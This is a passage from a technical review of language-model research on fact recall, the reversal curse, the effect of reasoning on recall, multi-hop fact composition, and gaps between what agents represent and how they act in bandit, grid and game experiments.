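That is a gap of 33 percentage points in a model for which the passage makes no difference. This is an extreme case because the mistakes are random, whereas a real model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others. But the gap is about the same size as GPT-5's.

Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. So it failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts by the full definition, but only 17% if we count just the direct questions. Roughly half of the apparent recall problem therefore comes from requiring both directions, and the definitions may slightly inflate the other half too. It is reasonable to expect someone who knows a fact to be able to use it in both directions, but this requirement means that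 "recall failure" includes many facts that the model gives readily when the question follows the order of the source text.

The same caution applies to rare facts, because a modest difference in how well a model has learned rare and popular facts can look like a large difference in recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited ones. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have usually stored rare facts but have trouble recalling them. However, suppose a model answered 89% of single questions about rare facts and 96% of those about popular ones correctly, and its mistakes fell at random. It would also recall 63% and 85%, while encoding about 99% of both.

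### The reversal curse

GPT-5's weaker results on reverse questions are a mild case of a problem that Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", and 30 others that put the name first, with each fact in 30 wordings.

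| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a model was trained on facts that put the name before the description and was then given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so its probabilities showed no trace of the right answer. Larger models, more data and additional facts stated in both orders did not help. But models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they are capable of the logic.

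Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When the researchers took the resulting pairs and asked for each parent's child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

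The failure fits what researchers have found about storage. If early layers add a subject's attributes to its activation, then training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" leads them to add the mother's name at "Cruise" but not the son's name at "Pfeiffer". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. When the model is trained on one direction only, the correct answer to a reverse question scores no higher than the wrong ones. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

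Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that the curse is a failure of recall, and that the models have the association in both directions. They reasoned that if a model had no link from the bassist to the band, reverse questions should be hard in any format, so they also asked them as multiple-choice questions with four options. There, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

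The first half of this conclusion doesn't follow, because multiple choice lets a model answer a reverse question by recalling facts in the direct order. Suppose the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed, and "Love and Money" is one of the options. A model that has stored only the link from the band to its bassist can start from that option, recall "Bobby Paterson", and find that it matches the question. The models may also have seen some of these facts in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that text from the internet probably contains the most common facts both ways. The result does show that the fact is somewhere in the parameters and that the right cue can bring it out, so in that sense the curse is a failure of recall.

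There is also some evidence that models store the two directions separately even when they can answer in both. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to restore hidden words in sentences. This raised accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities from nearly 0 to 86.4% for BERT and to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B. When the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy was 0%, so the models evidently had to be trained to predict that name from the words that follow it.

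Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse, and found them far apart. They also trained a linear probe to tell apart two kinds of step, from a fact to its reverse and from a fact to some other fact. In Gemma, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same subject. The two directions could still be connected non-linearly, but the simplest reading is that the model learned each fact twice, once in each direction.

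### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

Reasoning improves a model's recall of simple facts, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame. This is harder to explain than why reasoning helps with a long calculation, where each step uses the last. Recalling a year involves no such steps, and the model either has it in its parameters or doesn't. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning still helps.

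One study tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). On two sets of 1,000 questions, it measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more when k was large. It produced correct answers that the same model almost never found without it. If reasoning had only made likely answers likelier, its advantage should have shrunk as k grew. Complex questions did not benefit more than simple ones, although few questions were labelled complex.

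One explanation is that reasoning gives the model more computation, since every extra token adds another pass through the layers before the answer. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on the harder set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the easier one.

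Developers may have trained the model more with reasoning switched on, so the mode itself could have helped. The researchers therefore also tried including the sentence only once. This did worse than repeating it, so the length evidently matters. But on the harder set, performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

On a single attempt, filler gave most of the benefit of ordinary reasoning, where the reported accuracies were 27.9% and 56.9%. When the researchers gave more weight to results over many attempts, no amount of filler matched reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

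The reasoning rarely contained a chain of deductions, but it often mentioned related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did clearly better with the list than with filler of similar length. When reasoning was switched on and the list replaced the original reasoning text, the model did as well on the easier set as it did with full reasoning.

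Two examples separate the effect of extra text from the effect of related facts. Without reasoning, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the reasoning only restated the question and described a web search that the model couldn't run. Long filler also produced the correct year, but a single "Let me think." didn't. In the second example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler of similar length.

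Related facts might help partly by showing the model the answer. The researchers removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. The model might then only have to recognise it, which is easier than recalling it. Reasoning could help with reverse questions in a similar way. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list some actors, recall each one's mother, and stop at Tom Cruise. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

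They also found that reasoning mostly helps with facts a model has already encoded. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of those they had not encoded. This is consistent with reasoning helping retrieval, but facts that a model fails to encode are probably harder for it in every way, so other explanations would also predict a difference.

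### When the recalled facts are invented

If related facts help a model recall an answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in up to 100 samples of reasoning per question. On the harder set, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

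Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so these differences overstate the harm. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, plotting the share of correct answers after reasoning with false facts against the share after reasoning with only true ones. They found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where one would expect a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. But random error in the horizontal values flattens such a line even when there is no effect, so the slopes are weaker evidence than they seem. An invented fact may also be a symptom of failed recall instead of its cause. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical reasoning would be a more direct test.

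The connection is useful even if it is not causal. Keeping only samples whose reasoning stated facts and got them all right would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the easier one. This filtering requires an outside check of the facts, so the model could not use it to improve on its own.

### Training a model to recall

Developers usually train models to reason using mathematics and programming problems, and the reasoning this produces may not be the best kind for recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found signs of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The model answered 45.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised accuracy with reasoning to 61.2%, but it didn't help with mathematics.

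The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model reasoned about trivia questions and received a reward for correct answers, regardless of its reasoning. Accuracy on new trivia questions rose to 70.0%. It reached only 63.8% when they instead trained the model to imitate its own successful reasoning.

The training probably improved recall instead of adding facts. The reward depends on whether an answer is right, so it can only strengthen correct answers that the model already sometimes produces. Accuracy also rose on other question sets, from 30.7% to 34.9% on real Google searches and from 25.5% to 27.6% on questions that combine several facts.

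It is less clear what the model learned to do. Its reasoning grew only slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and did not look better to the researchers. The trained model often just wrote the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, accuracy went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. A model of this size may not have stored most of those facts, or it may have stored them in a form that this training could not help it recall. Testing whether it can complete the original passages would help distinguish these explanations.

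## Can a model combine facts it learned separately?

Some questions require a model to work something out from a fact, such as whether a birth date falls in an even month, or to combine two facts that never appeared together in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies, as they did when they measured storage capacity, so that they would know exactly what their models' training data contained.

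### From memorised text to answers

The researchers trained a small transformer on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. The researchers then trained the model further on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, so any knowledge it had of the people in the test had to come from their biographies.

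In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, which saw every biography 1,350 times, also failed. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

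To find out why, the researchers used probes to predict the employer from the model's activations at several points in each biography. With one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, and then almost always. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birth date and the university. A question contains only the name, so most of that cue is missing. When the sentence order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, so the name is the only reliable cue. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was 99.9% accurate before any of the attributes had appeared.

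Birth dates fit this explanation. In the fixed order, they always came immediately after the name, and the model got 33% of them right, far more than for most other attributes. Varying the order also seems to matter more than varying the words. Five rewordings in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, while five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70%.

A model can learn to answer questions about a person from a single biography if its original training includes questions about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into that training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the biographies, also treats varied text as necessary for a model to gain knowledge rather than memorise, but this result suggests that variety is only one way to gain it.

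### One operation on one fact

Allen-Zhu and Li then took models that could recall nearly every birth date and university subject, and trained them to do something simple with these facts. For some tasks they gave each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score. Communications scored 28 and music 99, so the difference between them was −71. The models either answered directly or first wrote down the relevant fact, such as "October". These are the accuracies after training on questions about 50,000 people:

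| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the subject's score is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two people has the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

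When the model wrote the fact down before answering, most of its remaining errors came from recalling the fact incorrectly. In a version with 10,000 people in the training set, it wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it had judged all of those months correctly and guessed in the other cases, its accuracy would have been 0.91 + 0.09 · 0.5 = 95.5%, close to the actual 94.2%. Training with written facts did little to improve direct answers. Models trained on examples with and without written facts were still only 55.0% accurate on the luckier subject task when they answered directly.

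Accuracy on even birth months rose steadily from 60.4% with 2,500 people in the training data to 95.3% with 50,000, which doesn't quite support Allen-Zhu and Li's description of this as a fundamental limitation of language models. A model can evidently learn to classify a fact without writing it down, but it needs thousands of examples for a rule with only twelve cases. With 100 subjects, even a larger model was still close to guessing after 2.5 million examples.

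When Allen-Zhu and Li tested inverse search, which means finding a person from their attributes, accuracy was near zero unless some attributes had come before the name in training. This was true even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. The failure is another case of the reversal curse, which models can sometimes get around by writing out steps. GPT-4 found the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number.

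GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It correctly gave the birth dates of 99% of 4,779 people from Wikipedia, but was right only 50.7% of the time about whether they were born in an even month. It could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing down the sum, so the arithmetic wasn't the problem. When asked which of two people was born earlier, it was right for 81.6% of all pairs, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that the difference reflects how many relevant examples GPT-4 saw in training. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 used a rough idea of when each person lived, which isn't precise enough to order people born a few years apart. In 2025, Allen-Zhu and Li reported that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 still failed on their examples.

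### Finding the middle entity in time

Answering "In which city was the performer of 'Imagine' born?" requires two facts. The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Liverpool. The question doesn't name Lennon, the middle entity, which many papers call the bridge entity.

If the model answers immediately, it has to do both lookups in a single pass through its layers. Suppose that layers 8 to 12 can add Lennon's birthplace to an activation that represents Lennon. They can do this if the model has identified him by layer 6, but not if it identifies him only at layer 20, because a pass never returns to an earlier layer. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, the name goes through all the layers from the beginning, so layers 8 to 12 can add his birthplace.

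In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. The two facts in a pair were always in separate documents, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

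The models recalled the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, these showed no sign of the combination either, as the right city was hardly more probable than a city from a different question.

The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriage facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the birthplace facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance.

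They next trained the model to represent the middle entity at layer 10. This worked on the training questions but not on new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that identified Hay early could use the result.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay in two mismatched ways. It learns whom Russ married by learning to produce an activation that makes "Hay" the next word, while it learns where Hay was born by learning to respond to the activation that "Hay" produces as an input. Training on the separate documents doesn't require these two activations to be alike. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it would explain why writing out the steps works, since that turns the output "Hay" into an input.

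### When two-step recall works

Direct answers were sometimes correct when both facts appeared in the prompt, where the model can read them through attention without retrieving anything from its parameters. Accuracy was also above chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document. The model may not be combining the facts in that case, because it can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions Russ and then Showing.

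The best evidence comes from tests that pair an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only by using what it already knew about Scala. Across many such questions, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly. It answered only roughly 20% correctly, so it can combine separately learned facts in a single pass but usually doesn't.

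Jack Lindsey and colleagues showed the same ability in Claude Haiku 3.5 with two facts from pretraining. When they swapped its internal representation of Texas for that of California, the model named a different capital.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for kinds of training text that would teach a model to combine facts. They added a friend and an enemy to each of 100,000 invented biographies and trained small models from scratch. For some people, the training text also included two-step facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The others appeared only in ordinary biographies.

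| Added text about some of the people | Two-step questions about these people | Two-step questions about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Two-step facts that leave the friend out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and in a database format | 76% | 1% |

In the last version, the model answered 82% of single-step questions about the other people correctly, so missing facts can't explain its 1% accuracy on two-step questions. In another version, it answered 97% of single-step questions correctly, but its two-step accuracy was also 1%. Even the 76% may not mean that the model combined facts, since it can store "the birthday of Anya's friend" as one more fact about Anya. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the model learned associations specific to each person instead of a general method. Accuracy on three-step questions never rose above 2%.

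Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in combined contexts during pretraining. This is too strong as a general rule. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen never appeared in such a context, yet Llama 3 could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language, Scala. The two results could both hold if the contexts of the middle entity, which links the two facts, matter more than those of the person. Pretraining text mentions Scala in many ways, including as something people use or like. In Karmim and colleagues' study, the people who never appeared in combined contexts had friends who never appeared in them either. Testing this explanation would require varying the middle entity's contexts separately from the person's.

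### What longer chains cost

Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a subject's vector can contain its attributes. They also calculated what a transformer needs to answer questions that chain relations, such as "the mother of the wife of x". Their setup has N subjects and R relations, each question chains k relations, and every answer is itself a subject.

Take a million subjects, ten relations and k = 3. There are 10 · 10 · 10 = 1,000 possible chains from each subject. Without written steps, Ravfogel and colleagues give two designs, both with three layers:

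- **Look up one relation per layer.** The vectors can be short, but each layer needs on the order of N · R = 10 million neurons to hold a complete table of facts.
- **Store the final answers in the subject's vector.** The vector needs room for R³ = 1,000 answers. If each takes 120 entries, as in the single-relation design, that makes 120,000 entries.

With written steps, one layer is enough, and a vector needs only about 1,200 entries to hold ten answers, plus a few to track the position in the chain. These figures are illustrative, because the theorems give only rates of growth. A fourth relation would raise the 120,000 to 1.2 million but leave the 1,200 almost unchanged.

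Writing out the intermediate step helps because it gives the model a new vector to use. Once the model has written the name of x's wife, it can look up that name in the embedding table and find her ten attributes, including her mother, so the vector for x doesn't need to contain anything about the wife's relatives.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound for models that answer directly. If W is the number of bits in the attention and feed-forward parameters and D the number of bits in one subject's vector, then

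W ≥ p · [Rᵏ · (log₂ N − 1) − D] − R · D,

where p is N/(2R²ᵏ), rounded down. In our example, p is 1,000,000/2,000,000, which rounds down to 0, so the bound gives no minimum at all. With ten million subjects, p is 5 and the bound is at most about 111,000 bits, which is negligible. A second bound matters only if the vectors are too short to hold even most of the single-step facts. For numbers like these, the theorems therefore show that written steps make a small model sufficient, but not that a direct answer must be expensive.

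In an experiment with 2,048 subjects, models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfectly accurate, even for chains of four relations drawn from a set of 16. Without written steps, accuracy dropped sharply as the chains grew longer and the number of relations increased. But the trained models had only one layer, so they couldn't look up one relation per layer, as a deep language model might. That approach requires copies of the same facts in several layers, which takes more parameters, but the number needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain instead of exponentially.

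### A city that no document names

Models have difficulty joining two facts, but Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that models can sometimes draw a conclusion from thousands of documents surprisingly well. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on statements about famous cities, with each city's name replaced by a label. Paris, for example, was "City 50337", and its distance from Sydney was given as 16,900 km. The training data gave only distances and directions to cities at least 2,000 km away, with some random error added, and never named Paris or France in connection with the label.

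After training the model on about 5,000 such examples per city, the researchers asked it which city each number stood for. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It also did better than a baseline at identifying the country and typical local food. The five hidden cities were all large and famous, so a model that had located one only roughly could still name it by picking the best-known city in the area. Even to locate a city roughly, though, the model had to combine many distances.

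The model probably worked out the location during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and asked for a direct answer, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The trained model is therefore unlikely to have recalled individual distances and calculated the location when asked.

A plausible explanation is that training made the activation for "City 50337" resemble the one for Paris, because this improves thousands of predictions at once. The model could then use what it knew about Paris when given the new name. Linking Russ and Hay wouldn't improve predictions in this way, since a model can predict every sentence about either of them without connecting the two. *Connecting the Dots* doesn't test this explanation.

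Results on other tasks were similar. Models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could often state the function if it was simple, such as x + 14, and could also invert it, presumably because they already knew such functions from pretraining. But when they had to apply one newly learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. They were also unreliable on more complex patterns.

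Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Their result shows that deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not be enough if other documents imply it, although they doubted that models of the time could infer complex real-world knowledge this way.

### How far the failures apply to newer models

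The controlled experiments used models that are now small or old, so their failures are no longer a good guide to the limits of the best models. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between direct answers and written reasoning was narrowing in larger models. But such questions can't establish whether larger models combine facts they learned separately, because the combined answer may appear in the pretraining text.

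Karmim and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that still found the gap in leading models of the time, including versions of Claude and Gemini.

Repeating the experiment with Russ and Hay on a current model, with written reasoning switched off, would show whether the model can chain two newly learned facts in a single pass.

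## Do models act on what they represent?

Writing out an intermediate step often lets a model combine facts that it can't combine directly. But a model can write down the right conclusion and then act against it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, which the player doesn't know. A player who always presses the best button so far may miss a better one, but trying the others uses up presses.

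A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a simple version,

score = average payment so far + √(1/n),

where n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. A button with an average of 0.6 after nine presses scores 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93. A button that paid 0.2 on its only press scores 1.2, so the rule gives it another chance. An untried button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button before repeating any.

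The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 presses each. It identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (Elsewhere the paper gives 64% for greedy choices. If the 21% and 58% are shares of all decisions, the model followed about 24% of its correct calculations.)

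Under these definitions, every greedy error was a failure to try something new, because if the best button tried so far isn't the best overall, the best one must be untried. The same failure can count many times, since a button still untried after ten presses produces another error at each of the next 40. Accordingly, Gemma 2 27B played almost as well as the rule when the researchers had it try every button at the start.

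Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the rewards they received. Both played better. With ten buttons, the share that the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for trying a new button raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap only in the largest model and not after training. The smaller models may also have become better at working out what to do.

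### Splitting a bad move into two losses

Gemma wrote out its calculations, so the researchers could compare them directly with its choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* attempts the same comparison with beliefs decoded from activations. In its experiment, gpt-oss-20b navigated a 9-by-9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid as text and was told whether it held the key, but it had no record of earlier steps. It reasoned in writing and then moved left, right, up or down. The 200 runs contain 3,194 decisions.

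To judge whether a move fits the model's beliefs, the researchers estimated each state's probability and its value to the agent. A state s consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Probes supplied the probability q(s), and the researchers inferred the value from the agent's moves. If the agent tends to go up when it could have gone left, the cell above gets a higher value than the cell on the left.

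Let v(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s. For a chosen action c, the researchers define

R = max over a of Σ q(s) · v(s, a) − Σ q(s) · v(s, c),

I = Σ q(s) · [max over a of v(s, a)] − max over a of Σ q(s) · v(s, a),

with each sum over all states. R is the belief-action gap, the value lost because the agent didn't choose the best action given its beliefs. I is the value of the missing information, which is how much the agent could gain by learning the true state before choosing.

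Suppose the agent could be in state A or state B, and a different action is right in each:

| Action | Value in A (belief 0.6) | Value in B (belief 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the agent goes right, R = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An agent that knew the state could always get 1, so I = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The two add up to 0.6, the agent's total expected loss compared with the best action in each state. The agent could have avoided the 0.2 by going left, but it would need better information to avoid the 0.4.

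To measure the effect of reasoning, the researchers also made the model choose a move immediately, without any.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact position decoded, new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one cell, new states | 95.5% | 60.8% |

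Reasoning made the moves more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though the agent's position became harder to decode. The model could still get the position from the grid, which stays in the prompt, where attention can read it at any time. The probes read only the last three tokens before the move, where the model may mainly need to represent the move itself.

The estimate of what the agent values is the weakest part of the calculation. The researchers fitted it separately before and after reasoning, and it predicted only 29.2% of moves from new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Since R compares the agent's moves with values inferred from its moves, R may have fallen partly because the second set of values fitted better. The decline is some evidence that reasoning helps the model act on its beliefs, but its size is uncertain.

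Three mistakes show the gap without relying on estimated values. In each, the agent tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, and the question may have made the model check something it hadn't checked when it chose the move.

### What changes the move

To find out when the model settles on a move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it answer. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through.

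Corrected beliefs explain few of the changes before that point. The researchers looked at 682 changes of preferred move and asked the model six questions about the grid before and after each one. At least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 cases. The model changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. The questions covered only simple facts, such as whether there was a wall on the left, so the model's beliefs about the route may have changed instead.

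The written reasoning strongly affected the move. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the prompt's original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence that called the second most likely move correct often changed the model's preference. It always did so when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

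Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, as often as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the most effective layer for these tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8% of the time.

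The comparison somewhat favors the text swap, which replaced all the reasoning the model had to go on. The activation edits left the earlier reasoning intact, and the model could still read it through attention. The probe also detected how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. The experiment shows that a property can be easy to decode at a place where editing it gives little control. It doesn't show that the model ignores its activations, since the text can affect the move only through them.

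### Games with known payoffs

When an agent plays a game with a payoff table, researchers don't have to infer what it values. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose between the actions with fixed probabilities. The prompt contained the payoffs, all previous rounds and an instruction to maximise the model's own points. A linear probe estimated the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations, usually more accurately than the model did when asked.

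The researchers calculated what the model would have earned by always choosing the best action given the decoded probabilities. This would have paid more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure is less damning than it seems, because the comparison uses the probabilities the model gave to both actions. Suppose that, given the decoded belief, one action is worth 4.8 points and the other 3.3. A model that picks the better one 90% of the time earns

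0.9 · 4.8 + 0.1 · 3.3 = 4.65

points on average. It loses only 0.15 points, but the game still counts towards the 95%.

The size of the loss is better evidence. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. If every game had the same stakes, this would mean it chose the better action about 67% of the time. Acting on the decoded belief would have gained 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they assumed that the model always took its most probable action.

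However, some of this loss has nothing to do with beliefs. In the paper's sample prompt, B scores 9.6 or 7.9 points and A scores 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The payoffs were random, so one action should be better against both of the opponent's choices in about half the games. A model that gets such a game wrong has failed to compare the numbers in the prompt. Measuring the belief-action gap would require looking at the other half separately.

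The models were also biased towards the letter A. When A was the best action, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability. Changing the labels showed that the bias was towards the letter itself, not the option listed first. The prompt also required a one-letter answer, so the model had to estimate the opponent's habits, work out the expected payoffs and choose without writing out any steps.

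Putting the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs, so at least part of the difficulty is in using beliefs, not just accessing them. Pushing the activations towards a different belief about the opponent moved play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, mostly closed the gap when there were two actions, but the gap returned when there were three.

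### Knowing whether a tool is needed

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested how models decide whether to use a tool such as a search engine, a choice that working agents make all the time. Their benchmark has 1,076 tasks, of which some always need external tools, some need none, and others are mixed. In one test, the model had to say which tools a task required without doing it. In the other, it did the task and could use tools as it liked. "Knowing" here means answering a question correctly, so the study doesn't use probes.

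The table compares versions of two models with and without reasoning:

| Model and tasks | Reasoning | Right judgement, wrong action | Wrong judgement, right action | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, tools always needed | no | 43.9% | 1.3% | +42.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, tools always needed | yes | 4.3% | 2.4% | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no tools needed | no | 23.1% | 14.6% | +8.6 |
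| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no tools needed | yes | 42.0% | 8.3% | +33.7 |

Without reasoning, Qwen often recognised that it needed a tool but failed to use the right one. Reasoning nearly closed this gap. For Claude, reasoning widened the gap on tasks that needed no tools, because the model became better at recognising these tasks but also used unnecessary tools more often while doing them.

An unnecessary tool call isn't always a mistake. With reasoning, Claude completed 96.2% of these tasks, and a careful agent may look something up even if it could probably manage without. The benchmark counts such a lookup as a wrong action because its definition of the right action ignores the value of checking. The Qwen result is better evidence of a gap, since a task that requires live data can't succeed without a tool. But it compares two separately trained versions of the model, so the improvement may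 come from training as well as from reasoning.

### The 53-point gap in patient triage

In a clinical study, Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen 2.5 7B's knowledge and its actions. They calculate the gap by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged in its answers (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (0.982).

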